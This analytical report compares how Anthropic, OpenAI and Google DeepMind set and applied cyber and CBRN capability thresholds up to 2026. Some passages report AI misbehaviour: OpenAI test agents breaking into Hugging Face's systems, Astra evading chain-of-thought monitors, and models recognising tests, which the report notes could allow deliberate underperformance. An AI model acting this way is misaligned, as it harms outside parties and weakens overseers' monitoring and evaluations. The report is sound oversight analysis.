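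| Red Team | Organizations authorized to carry out simulated attacks | None blocked; 34 succeeded |

A further level, Specialized Access, has the fewest blocks. It is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and interbank networks, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. Without safeguards, the model succeeded in 67.6% of attempts, nearly the same as the 68% under Red Team Access.

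An ordinary filter that sees only the text of a request may not be able to tell a criminal from a security tester, and the extortionist of 2025 gave the AI agent a false cover story. The levels make such a story harder to maintain by checking who is asking. But the test measured only how often the safeguards stop an attack. To estimate C, Anthropic would also have to measure how often they interfere with legitimate work.

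Anthropic used its discretion again in November 2026, when it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the policy still had no cyber threshold that would call for such a delay.

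### Whether a threshold was needed

People who think Anthropic could do without a threshold can point to these decisions. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when it judged the danger serious, without being bound by a 2024 definition that might have been wrong. It also detected both 2025 campaigns itself. A badly placed threshold could have blocked defenders for a year while attackers used other companies' models.

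Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what level of hacking ability led it to act in April, or what conditions would have to be met before it lifted a restriction. It might set the level higher next time, if a competitor has just released a similar model, and outsiders would have no earlier promise to hold it to. Anthropic showed good judgment in this case by restricting a model voluntarily, but it introduced its policy in 2023 so that people would not have to rely on its judgment alone.

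The opposite claim, that a written threshold would have brought in safeguards before the 2025 misuse, depends first on the threshold's wording. If Anthropic had simply turned its 2024 description into a threshold, both campaigns would have been doubtful cases. The espionage campaign seems to fit one of the listed examples, large intrusions that are hard to detect, but the description is of "destructive" attacks and espionage is theft. As for the extortion campaign, Anthropic might have argued that the attacks were ordinary and only the attacker's lack of skill was new.

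Jackson and colleagues think many companies have this problem. They criticize cyber thresholds for three faults, all of which Anthropic's description has. The first is concentrating on new and spectacular abilities, which can distract from common kinds of attack that AI makes cheaper. The others are using words such as "significant" and not specifying whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.

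The delay could have been longer if Anthropic had set the threshold at a model completing a whole attack alone. AISI's simulation would then have triggered it in April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. The attackers did not need full automation, because they could do the remaining 10 or 20% of the work themselves. Testing for full automation is still a reasonable way to detect a later danger.

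The trigger rule is the best reason to think a threshold would have helped. It required safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025 because Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with biology. Anthropic would probably have found it at least as hard to show that a model good at programming could not "significantly enhance" a cyberattack. If so, a cyber threshold would have required safeguards about four months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. The company could have extended the classifiers it had just built for biology to cover cyberattacks.

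It is less certain that the safeguards would have worked. They would probably have slowed the extortionist, who depended on the AI for skills he didn't have. A state-sponsored group has more patience and its own experts, and could have tried another company's model. Early cyber classifiers would also have made more mistakes than those of 2026, blocking some legitimate work. A threshold would therefore have improved the odds of preventing some of the misuse, but it would not have made the espionage campaign likely to fail.

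By August 2025, though, Anthropic knew that its models could help criminals. In the invented example, the large downsides of a cyber filter raised the trigger to a 50% probability of danger. For the kind of harm in the August cases, the probability was now close to 100%. Whether the safeguards were worthwhile depended only on how much harm they would prevent and how large their downsides would be. Anthropic could have published its conclusion even if it decided against them.

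Leaving cyber off the list of thresholds was defensible in October 2024, because Anthropic admitted it did not know where to set one and promised to find out. Dropping the subject from the thresholds in February 2026 is much harder to defend. By then the company had disclosed two serious campaigns and written tiers of cyber capability for California, and AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time by 40%.

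A cyber threshold would have required less of Anthropic by that time than in 2024. Under version 3.0, the thresholds come with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. But it must discuss in its regular Risk Reports whether its models have crossed the thresholds and whether its protections are good enough. A cyber threshold would at least have obliged the company to explain publicly why it restricted Mythos Preview and what it would need to see before releasing a similar model. That August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the policy's two revised thresholds, one for AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

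A better cyber threshold would probably have several parts. Jackson and colleagues propose measuring separate parts of the risk, such as what a model can do, how skilled the attacker is and how good the defenses are. They would then link these parts in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each part has a probability that changes with new evidence about the others. Experts would still have to guess many of the probabilities. But evidence like the August cases could raise the estimated risk at once, even if no model had yet passed a test of complete automation.

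## OpenAI's cyber thresholds from 2023 to GPT-6 Astra

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has had cyber thresholds since December 2023. In February 2026 it began treating a model as High in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top of the scale. Between those dates, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI applied High at a reasonable time or slightly late, but it did not use the following months to prepare for Critical, and in its rules for High it paid too little attention to what models might do during testing.

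### From four levels to two

In the 2023 beta, a model reached Medium if it made attackers more productive by a set amount, such as ">2x time saved", on tasks like turning a known flaw into an attack or avoiding detection. OpenAI reasoned that attacking a system is a scarce skill learned from experience, so a model that only sped up professionals would still lead to more or better attacks.

A model could reach High in two ways. The first was to find and develop prototypes of "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention", where "hardened" means strongly defended. OpenAI's example was an exploit that takes over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. The second was to carry out a whole operation by itself, given a detailed strategy.

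A model could also reach the Critical threshold in two ways. It had to be able to either produce working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects" or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal".

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels and reworded the others:

| Route | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
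| Medium | ">2x time saved" on key operations | No level | Removed |
| High, by exploits | "High-value exploits against hardened targets" | "Discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Mostly easier to reach |
| High, by operations | Whole operations from a supplied strategy | Whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Unclear |
| Critical, by exploits | "All software projects" | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
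| Critical, by operations | Novel attacks on hardened targets from a goal alone | The same | Unchanged |

The threshold for High by exploits is lower in one way, because a flaw can be operationally relevant without being worth a fortune, but higher in another, because the model now has to exploit the flaw and not just demonstrate that someone could. For whole operations, the new text doesn't mention a supplied strategy. If the model now has to plan the operation too, the threshold is higher. If a person may still supply the plan, it is about the same or lower, depending on how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target is.

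Overall, a model could reach either level sooner under the 2025 wording. The changes mostly made the rules stricter, even though a company rewriting its own rules has an incentive to loosen them.

Removing Medium had less practical effect, because OpenAI could release a Medium model without adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that each of the two remaining levels corresponds to specific commitments. But Medium contained the only number in the cyber section, the twofold measure. Jackson and colleagues noted that the reason for removing it is unknown. They also described it as the point at which a model became high-risk, although the beta put it one level lower. Researchers could have tested it fairly directly by timing security professionals on the same job with and without the model. By Anthropic's account, the attackers in the 2025 espionage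 campaign were already saving far more than half their time.

### Finding a flaw and using it

In explaining the beta's Low level, OpenAI wrote that it excluded vulnerability discovery because the harm came mainly from building an exploit and using it against a target. Finding valuable exploits did count toward High, so OpenAI's claim was limited to models that merely point out flaws, which it thought didn't add much danger.

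That was reasonable in 2023. Most reported flaws are of little use to someone who can't write an exploit, and a defender can fix a flaw as soon as anyone reports it. But this argument holds only if a person still has to write the exploit.

By 2026, finding flaws and exploiting them were hard to separate. OpenAI tested whether Astra could exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in its attack. A model that can do both can potentially exploit any flaw it finds. OpenAI had already included both discovery and exploitation in its 2025 wording of the High threshold. Its later analysis of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm also listed discovering advanced exploits among the skills that all of them had required.

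So the 2023 judgment was sound for a model that could only find flaws, but it was a poor guide to later models. It would have been safer to exclude discovery only while exploitation remained difficult.

### Treating a model as High

OpenAI rated all its models below High in cybersecurity through 2025, though evidence of High capability was growing by the end of that year. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

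OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on 5 March and was the first general-purpose model to have the High cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says the company could not be certain the model had the capability. OpenAI treated it as High because it had passed all of the "canary" tests, so the company could not rule the capability out.

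Each of the three tests covered one skill that OpenAI had found in severe incidents. Capture-the-flag challenges test whether the model can find and use exploits. CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, tests whether it can do this consistently. A cyber range, which is a simulated network, tests whether it can plan and complete an attack with several steps. OpenAI considered strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High.

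The cyber range shows the clearest change between models:

| Model | Scenarios passed, of 15 | Treated as High in cyber |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 (four not attempted) | No |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11 | Yes |

A pass means that the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with only a 10% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario about 81% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a model can complete the scenario reliably. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking both failed the scenario in which they had to avoid triggering the network's defenses. OpenAI acknowledged that none of the scenarios was yet a hardened target, although the definition of High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets.

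Outside testing was similarly mixed. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 88% of simulated network attacks and 48% of challenges in evading defenses. On a harder set of 11 long scenarios, the model solved five at least once, but its average success rate was only 11%.

The precaution was justified because both models had passed the tests OpenAI designed to give warning, although none of this evidence proves that either model was High. The canary rule is also an improvement on how OpenAI handled biology in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High but not the similarly capable o3. The rule leaves OpenAI less room to decide by convenience, because the company has agreed in advance to act when a model passes certain tests.

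### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High.

The stronger statement came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This time the company did not call it a precaution and said it believed Astra met the threshold. It gave several pieces of evidence:

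- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, which is why it made the newer set of V8 flaws. Astra beat Sol there by a wide margin while producing far less text.
- In an assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file.
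- Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

These are much closer to the wording of the threshold than the canary tests were. But the threshold requires "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes successes against only one browser, its JavaScript engine and one operating system. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts directed the model. The company may have had more evidence than it announced, and publishing details of unfixed flaws would be dangerous. The published evidence makes the decision look sensible, but it isn't enough for an outsider to confirm it.

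OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the Critical rating. The company at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI's safeguards include monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to the card, Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI noted that its evidence came largely from adversarial tests of this kind. Even so, this monitoring had helped make release acceptable, and it became weaker as the model improved.

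### Whether Astra meets the 2023 text

Astra almost certainly does not meet the exploit half of the original Critical level, which required working exploits "across all software projects". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of building exploits. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, so a perfect score may not be achievable, but a model that fails on even one feasible target does not meet the requirement.

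The word "all" causes trouble when combined with a rule like "act if you cannot rule the capability out". A single failure on a feasible target rules out a claim about all software, so the rule would hardly ever trigger. A company could keep pointing to some program its model had not broken, even if the model had broken into most others. When the beta came out, thezvi complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the Critical thresholds "seem too high". This was correct for the exploit half of the cyber level, and OpenAI fixed the worst of the problem in 2025 by changing "all" to "many".

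It is harder to judge whether Astra met the second half of the 2023 definition. Under that half, which OpenAI left unchanged, a model could also be Critical if it planned and carried out a novel attack given only a goal. Astra's browser attack might be part of such an operation, which would also involve choosing a way in, moving through a network and achieving the goal. OpenAI did not say which half Astra met, although its summary closely follows the half about exploits. If OpenAI had kept the 2023 text, it would have had to rely on the second half, and the announcement does not contain enough evidence that Astra met it.

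### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while being tested on ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

The intrusion is good evidence that OpenAI did not apply its High rating too early. Five months after the first High designation, a model with that rating took part in a successful attack on a real company. The agents did not have their production safeguards, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the attack, but a capability threshold is meant to describe what a model can do without safeguards.

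It also makes Sol's rating look less certain. Nobody had given the agents a strategy for attacking Hugging Face. If they devised one themselves, they came close to meeting the second half of the Critical definition. One could fairly object that Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, that the methods may not count as novel, and that the unnamed model may have done the hardest work. But OpenAI repeated in its 7 August announcement that Sol was High, without explaining how the intrusion affected that judgment.

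The main failure, though, was where OpenAI required protection, not where it set the threshold. It had foreseen this sort of danger and twice put the protection in the wrong place. In 2023 it required dependable evidence that a model would not start Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions, but only once a model reached Critical. In 2025 it moved protection against misbehaving models down to High, and warned that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. But this requirement covered "large-scale internal deployment", so it did not apply to the agents, which were taking a test.

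OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company changed its monitoring after the intrusion. Before, it concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its leading training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. If the monitors find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

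OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it watches, one of the few published figures for C, the cost of a safeguard. That is substantial, but small compared with the two-week pause in training that OpenAI imposed on its latest models after the intrusion. The company might have avoided that pause if it had been monitoring its tests all along.

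### Seven months between the levels

OpenAI made its first High designation in February and declared Astra Critical on 1 September, about seven months later. However, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule the capability out, whereas it concluded that Astra was Critical. A fairer comparison is with 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, which shortens the gap to six months.

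One explanation for the short gap between the High and Critical declarations is that OpenAI declared High late. Its models had improved very quickly by November 2025, and the espionage campaign using Claude had already shown that a rival's model could do much of an attacker's work. But capture-the-flag was only one of the three canary tests, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed barely half of the cyber range. Even if OpenAI had declared High in November, the gap would still have been short, at about ten months.

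Progress was also faster than expected. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI acknowledged how quickly models had improved at cyber tasks, and that the intrusion made it realize its safety assumptions were not strong enough. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about 2.8 times in seven months. At the 8-month doubling time the institute had estimated in November, the same growth would take about a year. The faster pace might therefore account for roughly five months of the difference.

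The High and Critical levels for cyber were probably too close together. OpenAI meant High to cover capabilities that amplify existing dangers and Critical to cover those that create unprecedented ones. That distinction is fairly natural in biology, where helping a beginner make a known pathogen differs from helping an expert design a new one. In cyber, both levels describe the same two abilities, finding and exploiting flaws and running whole attacks, and the Critical definition just uses stronger adjectives. A model that keeps getting better at the High tasks will therefore reach Critical without learning a new kind of skill.

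Closely spaced levels are not necessarily a mistake. Six months could be enough if the company treats the first level as a warning and uses the time to prepare for the second. The beta included a hypothetical case in which OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, stops training until it has safeguards, and requests an outside audit. With Astra, the company announced its concern after a few days of testing and released the model less than four weeks later.

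The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Sixteen months later, it had not done so. On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as in progress. On 1 September the company judged Astra by the April 2025 wording.

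In the meantime, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. It continued smaller training runs and, on 28 August, restarted a large run it had held back. Strictly, the halt applied only to a model that had reached Critical, and the new controls were in place by the time OpenAI said Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's approach is defensible, and the controls were serious. But OpenAI wrote them in a hurry while dealing with an intrusion, and its announcements list individual measures without setting a general standard that outsiders could hold it to.

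A better rule would make High the deadline for writing the Critical safeguards. OpenAI's framework already comes close to this for AI research, where it requires the company to have made significant progress on its preparations for Critical by the time a model reaches High. The cyber section has no such requirement. With one, OpenAI would have had to begin those preparations in February, or in December, when it was already planning for High.

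### Wording that tests cannot settle

Jackson and colleagues published their criticism of industry cyber thresholds in January 2026, just before OpenAI's designations began. Besides the faults that also apply to Anthropic's description, they objected to thresholds that treat a capability as either present or absent. They wanted companies to state probabilities instead, because a model may succeed at a task on some attempts and fail on others.

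OpenAI's definition of High doesn't account for how many failures an attacker can tolerate. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of Irregular's 11 long scenarios but succeeded in only 11% of attempts on average. Whether it can "automate" such operations depends on the attacker. A criminal who tries thousands of poorly defended companies may not mind failing nine times out of ten, but a spy who wants to stay hidden in one network would mind a great deal.

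They also criticized thresholds that have no clear baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021, but its cyber threshold refers to removing "existing" bottlenecks without saying when they existed. Read literally, if a competitor released a model that removed a bottleneck, an equally capable OpenAI model released a month later would not count as removing it. OpenAI has not used this argument, and its framework elsewhere requires risks to be new relative to the tools of 2021, but the cyber definition could easily include a date too.

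Some other companies have been more exact. Meta's threshold for finding new flaws, for example, requires finding ones that would take a team of human experts a month or more on average, and doing so for well below the black-market price. This is still difficult to test, because someone has to estimate how long the experts would have taken, but it at least defines what to estimate, which "operationally relevant" does not.

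More precise wording would have helped most with Astra. OpenAI could have specified how many systems count as "many", which kinds of system are critical and how often the model must succeed. Instead, the company decided when the evidence was sufficient. It seems to have decided responsibly in this case, at some disadvantage to itself. But the existing wording would have let a less cautious company wait until the model had compromised a few more systems before concluding that it had met the threshold.

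### Safeguards that depend less on the label

Since then OpenAI has begun to tie more of its precautions to stages of a model's development and use. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November, describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's standards. OpenAI also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

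This addresses the weakness the intrusion exposed, because a model gets some protection during testing whether or not anyone has decided what level it has reached. The levels still matter in deciding how much protection is enough. OpenAI says it judges its safeguards against each model's capabilities and access, so if it underrates a model, that model could pass every review with safeguards that are too weak.

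Outsiders will see more of the process than before. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. OpenAI made the agreement under political pressure, in the same week that California sued it, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control. The four organizations will examine, among other things, whether models deceive their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring works. None of the assignments ITPro describes is to check whether a model has reached High or Critical in cybersecurity.

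## Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts

Google DeepMind planned for uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a problem that Anthropic and OpenAI ran into. For each danger, its framework sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and a lower alert threshold, which is meant to trigger while the company still has time to prepare. Since 2025 Google has reported alerts for cyberattacks and for CBRN weapons, and it responded to both with extra safeguards. The cyber alert came at least eleven months before Google reported any doubt about whether a model was below the CCL. The CBRN alert gave no such advance warning, because the first model to trigger it might already have been at the CCL.

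### What an alert requires

In version 1.0 of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to run its "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model after the main training run, and it can make the model much more capable with little extra computation.

When a model passed these tests, the company had to write a response plan. If safeguards weren't ready, it would either pause deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. More testing can be a reasonable response, but this option allowed Google to respond to an alert without adding a safeguard.

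Version 2.0, from February 2025, introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped both fixed intervals. Google DeepMind instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and more often if progress made the buffer too small. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs, which suggests a smaller buffer than the original sixfold one. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that cyber capability is doubling every few months, so a marginal buffer might not last long. Google DeepMind may also change an alert threshold after a model triggers it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

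An alert does not require Google to tell anyone outside the company. Google's disclosure rule applies only to models that have reached a CCL and pose an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, and even then the company only "aims" to inform governments.

### The CCLs and their revisions

The first version had seven CCLs. Google rewrote all the ones it kept:

| Danger | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
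|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, non-experts | Significantly enable a non-expert to develop known threats | Significantly assist a "low-resourced actor", substantially raising the ability to cause mass casualties | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biology, experts | Significantly enable an expert to develop novel threats | No separate level | No separate level |
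| Cyber, weak targets | Fully automate opportunistic attacks | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks | No level |
| Cyber, serious attacks | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Autonomy | Acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware | No level | No level |
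| AI research, faster | Speed up research significantly, for example threefold | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example twofold | Speed up AI progress substantially, with no figure |
| AI research, automated | Automate the whole process at a fraction of human cost | Automate the whole process at a competitive cost | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

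In 2025 Google merged the two biology rows into a single CBRN level, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It removed the autonomy level because it thought the new "instrumental reasoning" levels covered most of the danger. Those levels describe a model that understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough to undermine human control.

Google DeepMind (2025) said the September revision "sharpened" the CCLs to identify the most critical threats. The new wording is tied more directly to harm, but it is harder to test. Experts can try to estimate whether a model cuts the cost of an attack tenfold, but "additional expected harm" also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Google acknowledges that its estimates of harm from CBRN weapons are highly uncertain. Anthropic had made the opposite change a year earlier,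 from describing a risk to describing an ability.

In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, but none for cyber. The stealth and situational awareness TCL replaced the instrumental-reasoning levels.

### The cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Google released it in late March 2025 without a model card, the short safety document that normally comes with a release. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, still deferred the detailed technical report until the models became generally available, which left the public without a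 detailed account of the model's tests more than a month after its release.

The alert concerned the second cyber CCL in the table, the tenfold cut in cost. Google tested for it with a "key skills" benchmark of hacking challenges in reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, was still past the alert threshold. It solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which are at the level of an experienced professional. The company concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL because it struggled with the hard challenges. Google had added safeguards and was testing more often.

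Google DeepMind's next large model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the 2.5 models, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November. It had more tools and longer runs than the earlier models, so some of the gain may come from better testing. Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of the challenges, but Google's experts counted both as solved because they thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

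The alert was already on, so this jump could not trigger it. Google had foreseen that the old challenges would soon be too easy and had commissioned 13 new ones that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, so Google concluded that the model was below the CCL. The alert worked as intended here, because Google had a harder test ready at about the time it needed one.

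The harder test doesn't quite match the CCL, though, because a model can provide a lot of uplift without ever finishing an attack alone. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each of the old challenges. If it did the same with the new ones, a model with a 50% chance of completing each of four stages would almost certainly have finished at least once. The score of zero therefore suggests that every challenge contained some step the model could hardly ever do. But an attacker can do that step personally, as people did in the espionage campaign with Claude that Anthropic disclosed the same month.

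This gap was smaller under the old wording, which required a model to make an attack ten times cheaper. That means removing at least 90% of the cost, so a model that gets stuck on an expensive step will usually fall short. If the step it can't do accounts for 20% of the cost, the attack becomes at most five times cheaper. Since September 2025 the CCL has required only "sufficient uplift", and Google has not published how much partial help is sufficient.

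According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policy documents, Google reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. This was almost eleven months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An alert is supposed to mean that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests, but by Google's account three more models had since come out without reaching it. This is only weak evidence that the alert threshold was too low. If each model had a 20% chance of reaching the CCL, and the rounds were independent, three in a row would fall short about half the time. Google might also have been too slow to recognize that a model had reached the CCL.

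### A CBRN alert without a warning

Google released Deep Think on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology. Google had tested Deep Think because it differed so much from earlier 2.5 models. It was the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold, and Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL.

Google based its Deep Think alert mainly on the judgment of 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. They worked through scenarios in which a person with few resources tries to carry out an attack, then estimated how much the model would improve that person's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every set of multiple-choice questions. Outside testers found that its answers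 were sometimes usable but also contained mistakes that only an expert would notice.

Other rows in the table of results have a yes or no, but here Google wrote that it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the CCL. It released Deep Think with safeguards against dangerous answers, limits on how fast people could use it, and monitoring in which specialists review conversations that software has flagged. It also wrote a safety case for these measures, which an internal council reviewed before launch.

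This was a responsible way to handle the doubt, but the alert had given Google no extra time. The company had expected to learn of the danger at least one round of testing in advance. Instead, it learned in a single round that a model was close to the CCL and might already be past it. A buffer based on training compute is poorly suited to a model like Deep Think, which improves partly by doing more computation when it answers.

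Google DeepMind announced in its November report on Gemini 3 Pro that "subsequent analysis" had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CCL. It did not describe the analysis. It had also rewritten the CCL in September, and did not make clear which wording it had applied.

Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Yet on the published tests, it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of laboratory-biology questions and about the same on SecureBio's virology test. The main change was in the framework, which Google described as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

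The new calibration may well be more accurate. Google had preliminary results from a laboratory trial, almost certainly the one by Hong and colleagues, in which few beginners finished the core tasks with or without a model. Its outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for people with technical training but gave others minimal and sometimes negative help. These findings are good reasons to think the August alert overstated the danger to the public from beginners. But Google published neither the old alert threshold nor the new one, so readers can't separate the effect of the new evidence from that of the new definition. The company kept its CBRN safeguards on, so the change didn't reduce anyone's protection.

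Neither model set off an alert for AI research. Google tested them on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, scored so that a careful human solution gets 1. Deep Think averaged 0.96, which was below the alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" it. Google published no alert score for this domain either. On the tests for undermining human control, both models passed 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth, and the company judged them below those CCLs too.

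### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that the company gave it first to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. These defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber guardrails. Other users would wait while the company strengthened its safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse. Google also had monitors that read the model's reasoning and could stop it from acting. Anthropic had given defenders a similar head start with Claude Mythos Preview that spring.

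Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates Argon's model card 13 October, two weeks after the announcement. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which reviews the card and the accompanying safety report, notes that Google's summary "cannot rule out various thresholds". Those thresholds could include TCLs as well as CCLs. If they include the cyber CCL, the first Gemini model that Google could not clear for cyber came about 18 months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

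By November 2025, Google also had a separate formal designation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which calls for the same kind of response as a confirmed crossing. Google can therefore classify a model as below the alert threshold, past it, possibly at the CCL, or at the CCL. It has not published a finding that any model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro was at the CCL.

The 217-page safety report is a great improvement on 2025, when the model card was missing. But thezvi often could not tell what its scores meant, and complained that Google switched between older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. He also noted that Argon recognizes tests more often than its predecessors did. This could undermine an alert, because a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it. Google had looked for this in Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the model sometimes recognized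 it was in an artificial setting, but found no sign that it was deliberately underperforming.

### Whether two lines worked better than one

Two thresholds make sense because some precautions are more disruptive than others. In the earlier hypothetical, a filter was worth applying at a 2% probability of danger, but halting training was worth it only at 20%. A company with one threshold has to take both precautions at the same probability, whereas a company with an alert threshold can apply the filter then and halt training only at the CCL.

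Google did apply filters early, but little would have changed except the label if it had decided in August that Deep Think was at the CBRN CCL. It had already written the safety case that a model at that CCL needs, and its security for the model's weights already matched the level it recommended for the CCL, the second on a scale developed by RAND. The cyber CCL mattered more in practice, because Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes cyber safeguards but no safety case for them.

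The design protected the public about as well as Anthropic's rule of acting when in doubt, because Google added protections when it first had doubts and kept them when the doubts receded. But Google's rules also allow a weaker response. Under version 3.1, for example, it may accept more risk from a model if another company already offers a similar one with poor safeguards. Anthropic ruled out that comparison in 2023.

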